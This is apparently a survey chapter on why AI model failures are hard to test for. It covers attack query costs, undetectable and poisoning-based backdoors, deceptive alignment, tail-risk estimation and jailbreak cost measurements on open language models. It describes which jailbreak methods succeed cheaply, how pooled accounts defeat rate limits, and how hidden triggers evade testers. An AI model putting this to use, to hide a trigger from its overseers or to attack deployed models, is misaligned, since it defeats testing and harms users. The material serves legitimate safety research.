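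If the allowed perturbations form a disc, no finite number of queries is enough, because the line could cut off a thin sliver between any two points the auditor has checked. A finite number is enough if the auditor accepts a small tolerance. A regular polygon with 23 corners fits between a circle of radius 1 and one of radius 1.01, so 24 queries, one at each corner and one at the input itself, can distinguish a line that enters the smaller circle from one that stays outside the larger.

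Tolerance does not help with classifiers that answer 1 at a single point of the plane and 0 everywhere else, because the auditor would have to query that exact point. This is the password model with infinitely many possible passwords, so no finite number of queries can certify such a classifier.

A perfect attacker who fixes all queries in advance also provides witness sets, since the answers must reveal which inputs are vulnerable. Ashtiani and colleagues used this connection to prove that robust learning needs about *t* log² *t* examples, where *t* is the VC dimension divided by the square of the target error. The theorem holds if some classifier in the class has zero adversarial risk and there is an efficient perfect attacker who queries only allowed perturbations of the listed inputs. The class must also be properly compressible, meaning that a small part of any training set is enough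 to reconstruct a classifier from the class that fits the whole set.

In the proof, the learner adds the attacker's queries for each training example to the training set. Any classifier in the class that fits this larger set in the ordinary sense is also robust on the original examples, because a perfect attacker would have found any weakness. The queries add only a constant number of points per example, so ordinary learning theory applies.

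The theorem implies that if robust learning needs a lot of data, no efficient perfect attacker of this kind exists. Ashtiani and colleagues took this as a sign that the difficulty of robust learning may not matter much against attackers with few queries. But Hanneke and Shaeiri have since proved that robust learning never needs much more data than ordinary learning if the learner can output any classifier, so the implication is now relevant only to learners that must choose a classifier from the class. It also rules out only perfect attackers, and an attacker who finds failures for 90% of the vulnerable inputs might need very few queries.

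### How much each reply reveals

A provider can limit the information in each reply as well as the number of replies. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) propose that an attacker who accepts a failure probability of ε needs at least log₂(1/ε)/*I* queries, where *I* is the number of bits one reply reveals about what the attacker wants to know.

As a general theorem this is wrong. If the attacker wants to know a yes-or-no fact and the reply states it outright, *I* is 1 and one query is enough, but for ε = 0.001 the formula demands ten. Their bound for a secret with *K* equally likely values is sound if no reply reveals more than *I* bits:

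*q* ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ *K* − 1)/*I*.

For a 128-bit secret, one bit per reply and a 99% chance of success, this gives 126 queries, close to the roughly 130 an attacker needs when the password model returns a score.

The experiments covered seven language models and three kinds of attack. An attacker who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries. Also seeing the scores behind the model's choice of words reduced this to about a hundred, and seeing its full written reasoning reduced it to a few dozen. For attacks that adapted to the replies, doubling the estimated leak roughly halved the number of queries. Attacks that only reworded a fixed set of requests did not benefit this way. These figures describe particular attack methods, and a better method could need fewer queries.

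### Rate limits, detection and pooled accounts

Suppose an attack takes 10,000 queries and a service allows each account 100 a day. The attack would take 100 days with one account but only a day with 100 accounts. The answers stay valid while the model stays the same, so attackers can also collect them slowly and share them. A rate limit protects a model only if the attack needs more queries than all the cooperating accounts can send during the model's lifetime. The provider can make attackers start over by retraining the model or redrawing its random choices, but only if the old attack fails on the new version.

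Providers can also look for attacks in progress. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) report in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* that attackers who see only an image classifier's labels often need up to tens of thousands of very similar queries. Detectors that search for similar queries also flag harmless ones, such as successive frames from a security camera. Lee and colleagues therefore add a test of how the classifier's outputs depend on one another over time. An attacker chooses each query based on the last answer, which creates a kind of dependence that should not appear in the outputs for camera frames.

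Their detector caught up to 100% of attack sequences and flagged at most 6% of harmless ones, compared with 97% and 42% for earlier detectors. A 6% false-alarm rate is still high for a large service. If one sequence in 1,000 is an attack, 100,000 sequences contain 100 attacks and produce about 6,000 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of alarms are real.

Some detectors examine each account separately, and an attacker can defeat these by spreading queries over several accounts. Others compare every query with a shared record of all users' queries, which makes extra accounts less useful. Both kinds look for patterns found in known attacks, such as similar queries. Query complexity counts queries whether or not they are similar, so a proof that an attack needs many queries does not imply that anyone will notice them.

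### Attacks that need few queries or none

Query limits stop working as soon as the weights leak, because anyone who has them can run the model privately as often as they like. Developers who publish their weights give up this protection from the start.

An attacker can also use the permitted queries to train a substitute model. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) proves that a polynomial number of queries is enough to copy any network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The attacker must see the network's numerical output, and the copy is accurate on average over Gaussian inputs. Chen and colleagues note that attackers might use such copies to construct adversarial examples. They suggest that adding noise to the replies might make copying provably hard, and that lower bounds on the number of queries needed for copying could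 help a provider decide how many to allow each user.

A copy that is accurate on average can still miss rare failures. Chen and colleagues give the example of a network whose output is zero except on one narrow interval. Finding an interval of width *w* takes on the order of 1/*w* queries. A program that always behaves well is a nearly perfect copy of the password model but contains no information about the password. Substitute models are more useful against classifiers whose failures follow from the general shape of the function, since a good copy has a similar shape.

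Sometimes an attacker can build a substitute for the target without querying it at all. Researchers have repeatedly found that inputs designed to fool one image classifier also fool others, and later found the same for prompts that get past language models' safety training. Lee and colleagues point out that a substitute has to learn from data that closely resemble the target's training data, and that building one is expensive for complicated models.

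The entropy theorem protects a classifier only if no single strategy works on many of the classifiers that training might have produced. An attack that transfers between training runs violates this condition. If it works on 99% of those classifiers, the lower bound on the queries needed for a 99% chance of success falls to zero.

Gluch and colleagues showed that this can happen for an extended version of any classification task, assuming only that secure public-key encryption exists. They attach an encrypted 0 to every natural input and define the correct label so that it flips if the encrypted bit is 1. The task is no harder to learn than before, because natural inputs never contain an encrypted 1. An attacker can attach an encrypted random bit instead. Any defender with limited computing power is then wrong about half the time, because it cannot tell which bit was encrypted without the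 secret key. A query limit does not stop this attack, because the attacker prepares it without contacting the model.

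## Failures that only the holder of a secret can trigger

Query counts and computing budgets measure how hard it is to search for a failing input, but not everybody has to search. A developer's testers may have no feasible way to find a failure even though somebody else already knows the trigger, or ordinary events will reveal it in a few years.

Hilton describes two failures that are hard to test for. In the first, a model misbehaves when the hash of its input begins with a long string of zeros. The model can check this quickly, but finding an input whose hash begins with 100 zero bits takes about 2¹⁰⁰ tries. As far as anyone knows, no secret makes that search easier, so the bounded-attacker definition handles this case well. In the second, a model checks for signs that the year is 2032 and behaves well until it finds them. Testers can change the dates on newspaper articles, but a capable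 model may detect that other details don't fit. In 2032, users can trigger the failure unintentionally by sending the model genuine articles.

Christiano's example is a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit challenge number whose factors nobody has published. The model can check the factors with one multiplication, but testers who can't factor the number can't produce the failing input, even if they can read every weight. However, people keep factoring larger numbers, and once somebody publishes the factors of RSA-2048, anyone can trigger the failure by pasting them into a prompt, even though the model hasn't changed.

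A similar hypothetical model fails only when its input contains a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. When alignment researchers first discussed this example, nobody knew whether a proof existed, so testers could not even have shown that a failing input existed.

### Undetectable backdoors

A dishonest trainer can create such a situation on purpose by planting a *backdoor*, a hidden failure that is triggered with a secret key. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model is accurate, but the company can use its key to change a few minor details of any application so that the model approves it.

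They define two kinds of undetectability:

- A backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if no efficient algorithm that only queries the model can tell it from an honestly trained one.
- A backdoor is *white-box undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can tell the two apart even with the full weights and the training data.

If one-way functions exist, a backdoor that is undetectable with black-box access can be planted using any training method. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved white-box undetectability only for two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer, assuming certain lattice and graph problems are hard.

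These results limit what any efficient test of robustness, existing or future, can establish. Suppose a training method always produces classifiers with no failing inputs, and that a white-box undetectable backdoor exists for it. A dishonest trainer can then produce a classifier that has a failing input close to every input. If honest classifiers pass an efficient test 99% of the time, backdoored ones must pass at almost the same rate, because otherwise the test could be used to tell the two kinds apart. A pass therefore gives almost no evidence about whether a classifier has no failing inputs or has one close to every input.

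The black-box version also has a property that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call *non-replicability*, which means that somebody without the key learns nothing useful from watching others trigger the backdoor. If the honest training method leaves no failing inputs, then no efficient algorithm without the key can find a failure in the backdoored model, even by reading its code. The model is then computationally robust against everyone except the holder of the key, against whom it has no robustness. Somebody reading the code might still notice that something was added to it.

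The bank could demand a proof that the company carried out the agreed training procedure. Producing one takes much more computation than training alone, and the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because in the white-box results the trainer tampers only with those numbers. Such a proof doesn't help a client who relies on the company's expertise to choose the procedure. The client also can't count on some further training to remove a backdoor, since Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that some backdoors survive it unchanged.

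### Backdoors that unlimited computing power cannot detect

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) proves a stronger result for a restricted class of deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* input values into *m* numbers, and the later layers must roughly preserve distances. The inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range.

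For these networks, honest and backdoored training produce nearly the same probability distribution over complete sets of weights. So even a tester with unlimited computing power can tell them apart with an advantage of at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors. If the first layer compresses the input 10,000-fold, this bound is about 1%.

A failure here is a pair of different inputs that the network maps to almost the same output. In a small demonstration, the network's output for an altered picture of an ankle boot was much closer to its output for the original than to its output for another picture of a boot. Someone who holds the secret can take any input and produce a second one that forms such a pair with it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, finding any comparable pair without the secret is infeasible.

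A tester with unlimited computing power could find these pairs by exhaustive search, but honest networks of this kind contain them too, so finding one would not prove tampering. Nobody can feasibly find the failures in an honestly trained network, whereas someone who holds a secret key can trigger them at will, and examining the weights does not help determine whether anyone holds such a key. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, for one of the 2022 white-box backdoors, somebody without the key can efficiently find stronger failures than the key provides.

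### A game in which the defender sees the trigger

If a tester cannot recognise a backdoored model, a monitor might still recognise the trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution *D* of inputs and an original function *f* from a known class.
2. The game draws a trigger *x*\* at random from *D*.
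3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must give a different answer from *f* at *x*\*, but it can differ from *f* on at most a share ε of inputs from *D*.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to decide which.

The defender can read the function's full description and draw further inputs from *D*. A class is ε-*defendable* with confidence 1 − δ if some defender strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

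The order of the moves matters. The class of password models, for example, contains one function for each possible string. If the attacker could choose both functions after seeing *x*\*, they could use *x*\* as the password of the original function and a random string as the password of the backdoored one. Whichever function the defender received, its password and the input would be random and unrelated, so the defender could only guess.

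With unlimited computing power, the defender's best possible confidence is 1 − *d*ε, up to a constant factor on *d*ε, where *d* is the VC dimension of the class. So the defender nearly always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*. The winning strategy is to predict the function's answer on the suspicious input from its behaviour on other inputs. The defender uses the given function to label a random sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs, which has at most a 20% chance of including one where the attacker changed the function's answer. The defender then learns a new function from the sample and uses it to predict the answer on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with many samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises an alarm if the vote disagrees with the given function.

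For *d* = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶, each sample has about 200,000 inputs, and Christiano and colleagues' proof gives an error probability of roughly 1.5%.

If ε is well above 1/*d*, even an unlimited defender can only guess. The attacker can make *D* uniform over *d* inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Changing the label of one input then affects only 1/*d* of them, and the resulting function looks as plausible as the original.

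The general strategy takes exponential time, but an efficient defender can use the same idea whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. Learning is not always necessary. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If *D* is uniform, the defender only has to count how many bits the tree checked on the suspicious input. Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε is below 2⁻⁴⁰. Two trees that disagree on the trigger also disagree on every other input that follows the same two paths. These inputs must make up a share below 2⁻⁴⁰, so at least one of the paths must check more than 20 bits. In an honest tree, a random input follows a path that long with probability at most 1,000 × 2⁻²¹, or about 0.05%, so a long path almost always means a backdoor.

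The efficient defender loses if the class is rich enough to hide how its functions work. Assuming that one-way functions and a strong form of program obfuscation exist, Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing for circuits of polynomial size, even if the attacker changes only one answer out of 2ⁿ. A defender with unlimited computing power would win easily.

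#### How far the game applies to a deceptive model

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves cooperatively when its inputs suggest that it is in training and uncooperatively otherwise. The analogy is imperfect because a backdoor's trigger is drawn at random from the training distribution, while the articles that set off the 2032 model are inputs it responds to differently because of how it developed. Relearning the function from samples may not remove the deception, because a similar learning process produced it.

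Christiano and colleagues doubt that ordinary training would produce their obfuscated circuits, but think trained networks could be obfuscated in a looser sense. In their construction, the defender could easily spot the trigger if given one extra piece of information about how the attacker built the function. The defender of a real model has the whole training history.

They hope for more defences like the one for decision trees, which examine how the function computes its answer. Looking for unusual activity inside the model is not enough in general. They give an example of a Boolean formula that differs from a simple one on exactly one input, yet on random inputs every gate receives each possible pattern of values at least an eighth of the time. The trigger therefore doesn't produce a rare pattern at any single gate.

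### Triggers taught through poisoned data

The backdoors described so far need a trainer who controls the model directly. But an attacker may only be able to *poison* the training data by adding examples with chosen labels. Kaneko (October 2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asked whether such an attacker could teach a model to recognise triggers by a rule that no efficient defender could learn. The defender needs the rule because blocking individual triggers is of little use if the attacker can keep generating new ones.

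Kaneko proved that this is impossible if the rule enters training only through the labels and the labelled inputs come from the same distribution used to evaluate the backdoor. Anyone who runs the training procedure on labelled examples gets a model that misbehaves on triggers and behaves well on other inputs. Inputs can then be classified by checking whether the model misbehaves on them, so the training procedure is an algorithm for learning the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run it too. If the attacker's model misses 5% of triggers and misfires on 3% of other inputs, the defender can expect a classifier that is wrong at most 5% of the time.

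Conversely, if no efficient algorithm can learn a rule, no efficient poisoning attack can install it. A secret key doesn't change this, because a defender with full access can read a key in the prompt, and a key in the weights was learned from the training labels. The model must misbehave when the trigger is present and behave normally when it is absent, since a model that misbehaves on every input has not learned any rule.

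#### Experiments on four language models

Kaneko tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In each run, the attacker and the defender fine-tuned the same base model on equally many labelled examples. The attacker trained it to give a fixed response to triggers, and the defender trained it to detect them.

In the first experiment, inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, each number was multiplied by a secret weight, and the list was a trigger if the sum of the results left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Another experiment used three published attacks whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style or a statistical pattern of words. The table gives accuracy on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers, compared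 with 50% for guessing.

| Trigger rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Secret weights on all positions | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Word statistics | 90% | 88% |

Both rules for number lists depended on a secret, but the defender failed only against the hard one, and the attacker also failed to teach that rule to a model. The attacker's models classified 82–87% of their training examples under the hard rule correctly, so they had memorised many examples without learning the rule. With only 16 numbers, the hard rule is too small to be cryptographically secure, but the experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning, which a poisoning attacker depends on, cannot learn it.

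Kaneko also varied the difficulty of a rule that requires *k* particular strings to appear together, with *k* from 1 to 10. Both sides needed more examples to reach 95% accuracy as *k* rose. Their medians were equal or one step apart on a scale where each step roughly triples the number of examples.

#### The defender needs examples of the trigger

The theorem assumes that the defender has representative inputs with correct labels, including triggers. Having the weights does not provide these. Kaneko suggests getting them from red teaming and investigations after an incident, and treats the difficulty of obtaining them as a separate problem.

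One part of the *k*-string experiment measured how much the defender loses by not having the correct labels. The defender ran an existing search method on the backdoored model to propose likely triggers, and labelled inputs by whether the model misbehaved. For *k* up to 2, this worked as well as having the correct labels, and for *k* from 3 to 8 it took about one step more data. At *k* = 10, most runs did not reach 95% accuracy with 10,000 examples.

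The assumption removes the whole difficulty for the RSA-2048 model, because a defender who has even one labelled trigger already has the factors. Without one, the defender has nothing to learn from. Kaneko's theorem is therefore useful against rules with many triggers, once some of them are known. It does not cover trainers who alter the weights or the random numbers, attackers who use the secret to optimise the poisoned inputs themselves, or models that develop a trigger without anyone labelling examples of it.

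### Limits of adversarial training

Adversarial training can correct only the failures that its search finds. To find the RSA-2048 model's failure, the search would have to factor the number, and until it does, training gets no signal about the failure.

In 2018, Christiano surveyed three approaches to preventing catastrophic failures in the worst case: adversarial training, verification and transparency. He was concerned with malign failures, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal, rather than benign failures, in which a system performs badly because an input confuses it.

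Verification would prove that no input causes a malign failure, but it requires a formal definition of such a failure. Christiano suggested using a slow, trusted model as the definition and verifying that a faster model never does anything the slow one would classify as catastrophic. Verifying anything interesting about a large model is also very hard computationally, though he hoped developers could train models to make this easier.

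Transparency means looking at what a model computes internally. Christiano argued that gradient descent makes a model competent only at things it does during training, so a competent malign failure must use computation that is also active on training inputs. The RSA-2048 model, for instance, has to check ordinary inputs for the factors, and somebody who understood its computation could notice the check. But if a developer trains away every failure that transparency tools reveal, the remaining failures may be ones the tools cannot reveal. Christiano thought that unless the developer is very confident in the tools, finding even one failure with them should count as a near miss and lead to a serious redesign.

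### Relaxed adversarial training

Christiano also proposed *relaxed adversarial training*, which makes the attacker's task easier by letting it describe a kind of input, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", instead of producing an example. An overseer, which is more capable than the model and can inspect it, then judges whether the model would behave unacceptably on such inputs. The overseer doesn't need to know the factors either.

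The descriptions need some restriction, because "an input on which the model causes a disaster" describes a failure of any model, however safe, so no model could pass. One later version of the proposal deals with this by multiplying the estimated probability that an input of the described kind occurs in use by the estimated probability that the model behaves unacceptably if it does. If the overseer puts these at 1% and 90%, the training penalty is 0.9%. For a safe model, an input that causes a disaster has almost no chance of occurring, so the penalty for that description is close to zero.

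This moves most of the difficulty to the overseer, who has to predict how a model would behave on inputs that nobody can construct. That requires much better transparency tools than developers have. A model might also learn to look acceptable to the overseer while keeping the failure. Supporters reply that the check only has to work before a model becomes deceptive, because it is meant to prevent deception from developing.

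### Removing a failure without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents defences that remove a backdoor without detecting it, and compares this to washing germs off your hands without seeing them. The defences adapt an idea from the 1980s for correcting unreliable programs.

A defender can avoid planted triggers when the task is to decide whether a string has an odd number of ones. Suppose a model gets 1% of all strings wrong, and an attacker has chosen which strings. To classify a string *x*, the defender draws a random string *r* and flips the bits of *x* wherever *r* has a one. The defender then runs the model on *r* and on the flipped string, but never on *x*, so a trigger planted at *x* has no effect. The string *x* has an odd number of ones exactly when the two correct answers differ. Each of the two inputs is by itself uniformly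 random, so both answers are right with probability at least 98%, and a majority vote over several draws of *r* makes an error very unlikely.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues constructed defences of this kind for data whose true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a class of Boolean functions that includes shallow decision trees. These defences need only black-box access to the model and assume nothing about it that they could not check directly. But the researchers proved that no such defence works for every data distribution, so a defence must assume something about the true labels.

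Randomized smoothing fails here because it queries the model only near *x*. An attacker can corrupt the whole neighbourhood of one chosen input without noticeably affecting average accuracy. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proposed a form of smoothing in 2022, but it works only if the defender knows a limit on how far the attacker will move an input.

This guarantee differs from the one in the defence game, where the attacker chooses the distribution and the game draws the trigger. Here, the attacker can choose the input but not the distribution, which nature provides. The defence guarantees an answer that is essentially the same whether or not the model has a backdoor and that is accurate on average, though it can be wrong on a particular input. Language tasks have no known structure that would let the defence answer an arbitrary request by combining a model's replies to random requests.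 Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could eventually work on real models.

### Estimating failures from a model's internals

A tester might also estimate the probability of a failure without producing one. Nobody can feasibly find an input with a particular 256-bit hash, but treating the hash as random gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ that a random input has it. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes similar estimates for neural networks. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If they are independent, the probability is 10⁻⁴⁰. The estimate reveals a failure that no feasible number of tests would find, and the developer can train the model to lower that probability.

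To test the 2032 model, Hilton would randomise the details that testers can't predict, such as the president's name, so that the resulting distribution includes at least one convincing article. An estimator might identify three neurons that each check one detail and establish that the model would misbehave if all three fired, even if nobody knows what makes each one fire. A tester could also specify the distribution indirectly, for instance as all inputs whose hash begins with many zeros.

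One simple method approximates the distribution of values in each layer and uses it to calculate the distribution in the next. This can miss how values are related. If a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function twice and compares the results, they always agree, but a layer-by-layer estimate may treat them as independent coin flips and put the probability of agreement at 50%.

#### Measured results

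The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* tests methods for estimating how often a small language model would choose a particular next token on random inputs, such as strings of unrelated English words. The models had one, two and four layers. The researchers used eight input distributions and 256 target tokens for each, with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could use about as much computation as 65,000 runs of the model. If a token's probability is 10⁻⁷, that many random runs have less than a 1% chance of producing it even once.

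The best method based on internals splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can then combine the first part of any sample with the second part of any other, so 65,000 samples give about 4 billion artificial ones. It did better than random sampling but worse than two versions of importance sampling, which search for inputs that produce the token. A simpler method that fits a normal distribution was barely better than always giving the same estimate.

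Importance sampling cannot help with the hash example, because it has to find failing inputs. The Alignment Research Center is therefore still working on estimates based on a model's internals. Hilton reports that such an estimate outperformed random sampling for a one-layer network with random weights. Trained networks are much harder, because an estimator has to find the structure that training created. He also concedes that an estimator may need someone to point out a backdoor first, because no efficient method can always detect one.

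#### Does the method fit its purpose?

In a LessWrong post, a former researcher at the center argues that the method doesn't solve the problem that motivates it. The RSA-2048 trigger has an extremely low probability under any distribution testers can construct. If they insert random primes of the right length, for example, the chance of including a correct factor is about 10⁻³⁰⁵. Even a perfect estimate of the risk would be so small that training against it would have no effect, yet the model would still fail if somebody published the factors.

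The critic also doubts that anyone can describe a distribution in which every sample looks real to a capable model. Even on a realistic distribution, features that lead to a catastrophe may tend to occur together, and the model's weights might not contain this fact about the world. The critic counts the experiments as a negative result for the center's own methods, since importance sampling did better than they did. The critic says a useful estimator would have to handle questions such as how likely ChatGPT is to answer ten random English words with at least 100 words that end in a death threat. So many unlikely stories could lead to that ending that no one could add up their probabilities.

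The Alignment Research Center accepts that its estimates will miss triggers that testers don't know about or cannot produce. It hopes to use whatever the AI knows, so that if a model expects to encounter a particular input, the estimate includes that expectation. The critic replies that this requires extracting beliefs from a model that has a reason to hide them, which is the problem the center started with, and sees no proposed solution yet.

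## Measuring the cost of attack on real models

Nobody can yet work out from a model's internals how hard its failures are to find, so researchers attack the model and record how much effort it takes. A successful attack sets an upper limit on the effort needed. If one method finds a failing input in two hours, the fastest method takes at most two hours. Later attacks can lower that limit but not raise it, as long as the model doesn't change. A failed search sets no lower limit, because a method that nobody tried might have worked in a minute. Researchers have proved lower bounds on the number of queries an attack needs, but the proofs rest on assumptions that nobody has verified for a deployed chatbot.

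Researchers have often mistaken failed searches for robustness. Some early defences for image classifiers hid the gradient, which attackers use to work out how to change an input. Gradient searches then failed, so the defences looked strong. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner worked around the missing gradient and found that the failing inputs were still there. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Nasr and co-authors in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against 12 defences whose original tests had reported almost no failures.

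The choice of attack also affects how robust current models appear. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Both models blocked nearly all attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way, and most of the successful attacks adapted to the model's replies. A test that used only the fixed disguises would have found very few failures in either model.

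### Risk-compute curves

Suppose one model complies with a harmful request on the first attempt, while another refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. A test that allows ten attempts gives both an attack success rate of 100%. Ehghaghi and colleagues propose measuring the difference with the *work factor*, an older concept from computer security for the amount of computation an attacker needs to break a system.

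They measure computation in arithmetic operations. Running a model with *N* parameters on *L* tokens takes about 2*NL* operations, so 250 tokens take an 8-billion-parameter model about 4 trillion. Computing gradients adds about twice that number. The *risk-compute curve* plots the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded against the average computation spent per request, for each budget of up to ten queries. The *compute to 50% risk* is the average computation per request for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on at least half of the requests. If ten queries are not enough, they set it to infinity.

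The experiments covered ten open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and two collections of harmful requests, HarmBench (200 requests) and JailbreakBench (100). One attack used ready-made prompt templates, another had a second language model rewrite the prompt after each refusal, and the third ran a gradient search using the target model's weights. Each combination ran with ten random seeds, and a language model judged whether the answers were harmful.

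The table gives some of the HarmBench results. The first number is the compute to 50% risk, in trillions of operations, and the percentage is the success rate within ten queries. The four Tulu 3 models are successive training stages of one 8-billion-parameter model.

| Model | Gradient search | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, base model | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
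| Tulu 3, after training on example answers | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Tulu 3, after training on preferences | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| Tulu 3, after reinforcement learning | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
| Qwen3-4B | not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

The highest finite operation count, 521 trillion, would take about five seconds on hardware that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second. Real runs are slower because the count doesn't include delays such as moving data in and out of memory. On the single processor that Ehghaghi and colleagues used, a gradient search took 3 to 10 hours for 200 requests, or one to three minutes each. 521 trillion operations is about 2⁴⁹, compared with about 2¹²⁸ to break a cryptographic scheme with 128-bit security.

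Attackers can also choose the method that needs the least compute. For all nine models that Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked directly, that method was the templates, which succeeded on half of the requests using between 8 and 52 trillion operations, or about half a second at most. Gradient search needs a lot of compute, but that gives these models little protection because attackers can use the templates instead.

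### Training that lowers the cost of attack

In Tulu 3, the first training stage after the base model gave the most protection against attack, and later stages removed some of it. The computation needed to break half of the requests with templates fell from 52 to 41 to 26 trillion operations. Rewriting and gradient search had not broken half of the requests before preference training, but they did afterward. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained few attacks, and that the rewards used in reinforcement learning may have weakened the model's refusals.

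Extra safety training had mixed effects on Qwen3-4B. Against the safety-trained version, Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, rewriting attacks took more effort and succeeded less often, and template attacks took slightly more effort. But the success rate of gradient search rose from 36% to 67%. The extra training had used attacks written in ordinary language, while gradient search often produces strings unlike ordinary text.

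The effect also varied by subject. With templates, the safety-trained model took about five times as much computation to break on harassment as on cybercrime, so somebody planning a cybercrime needed less than the model's average suggests. For cybercrime and illegal activities, attackers even gained more per operation from the safety-trained model than from the original. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that safety training covers some subjects much more thoroughly than others.

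Larger models take more compute to attack, partly because they take more compute to run. Between the 0.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the compute needed to reach 50% risk rose 20-fold for gradient search. Each step of that search takes about 15 times as much compute on the larger model, which accounts for most of the increase. For templates, the compute rose only 2.8-fold, and the success rate within ten queries hardly changed (99% and 94%).

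An attacker can save compute by optimising attacks on a small model and then using them on a larger one. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised attacks on a 0.5-billion-parameter model and tried them on an 8-billion-parameter model without using the larger model's weights. The attacks worked on 15% of the requests, and using more compute for the optimisation made little difference.

All of these costs are upper limits. None of the three attacks was designed around a particular model's defences, and Ehghaghi and colleagues expect adaptive attacks to do better. The judge also made mistakes. The rankings were still consistent across the two collections of requests, with a rank correlation of 0.91 or more on every measure.

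### Success over repeated attempts

An attacker who can retry cheaply needs only one success. If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability of at least one success in *N* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

With *p* = 1%, this is 63% after 100 attempts and 99% after about 460.

Models resist some requests better than others, which makes the average success rate rise more slowly as attempts increase. Suppose *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 10% for half of the requests and 0.01% for the other half. The mean is about 5%, and if every request had that rate, attacks would succeed on 99.4% of them within 100 attempts. With the uneven rates, they succeed on nearly all of the easy half but only 1% of the hard half, or about 50% overall.

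If the success rates per attempt, *p*, are spread smoothly down to zero, the share of requests that survive *N* attempts can follow a *power law*, shrinking roughly in proportion to *N* raised to a fixed negative power. For rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of (1 − *p*)ᴺ is exactly 1/(*N* + 1), so 10% of requests survive nine attempts and 1% survive 99. The share shrinks more slowly if more of the rates are close to zero. With an exponent of −1/3, for example, an attacker needs 1,000 times as many attempts to reduce the survivors tenfold.

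In 2024, Hughes and colleagues reported a power law for attacks that try many random variations of the same prompt. In 2026, Feng and colleagues derived a power law from an assumed spread of success rates, and Halder and colleagues reported that the power law changes to a faster, exponential law after enough attempts. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), Biroli disputes both the fixed power law and the explanation of the exponential part.

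In Biroli's model, the logarithm of the success rate is roughly normally distributed across requests, so extremely resistant requests are rarer than a power law requires, and the exponent keeps rising with the number of attempts. In tests with 400 harmful requests, the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Making ten times as many attempts removes about a fifth of the surviving requests at an exponent of 0.1, and 99% of them at an exponent of 2. A developer who measures the exponent over a few attempts and assumes it stays constant will therefore overestimate how many requests survive a long attack.

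Biroli fitted the model to at most 100 variations of each request and predicted the share of requests that would survive up to 10,000. For two Qwen models, the predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 2 for the method of Feng and colleagues. Biroli attributes the exponential part of the curve to the size of the test set. Once attacks have succeeded on every request but the hardest, the curve depends only on that request, whose chance of surviving, (1 − *p*)ᴺ, falls exponentially. In larger test sets, the exponential part began later.

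The absolute success rates are much less certain than the shape of the curve. When people checked a sample of answers from one model, they judged only 14% of those flagged by the main automated judge to be harmful, but 79% of those flagged by a stricter judge. Biroli's law fitted the data under either judge. The law covers only independent random attempts, so it does not describe attackers who learn from each refusal. It is also limited to open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

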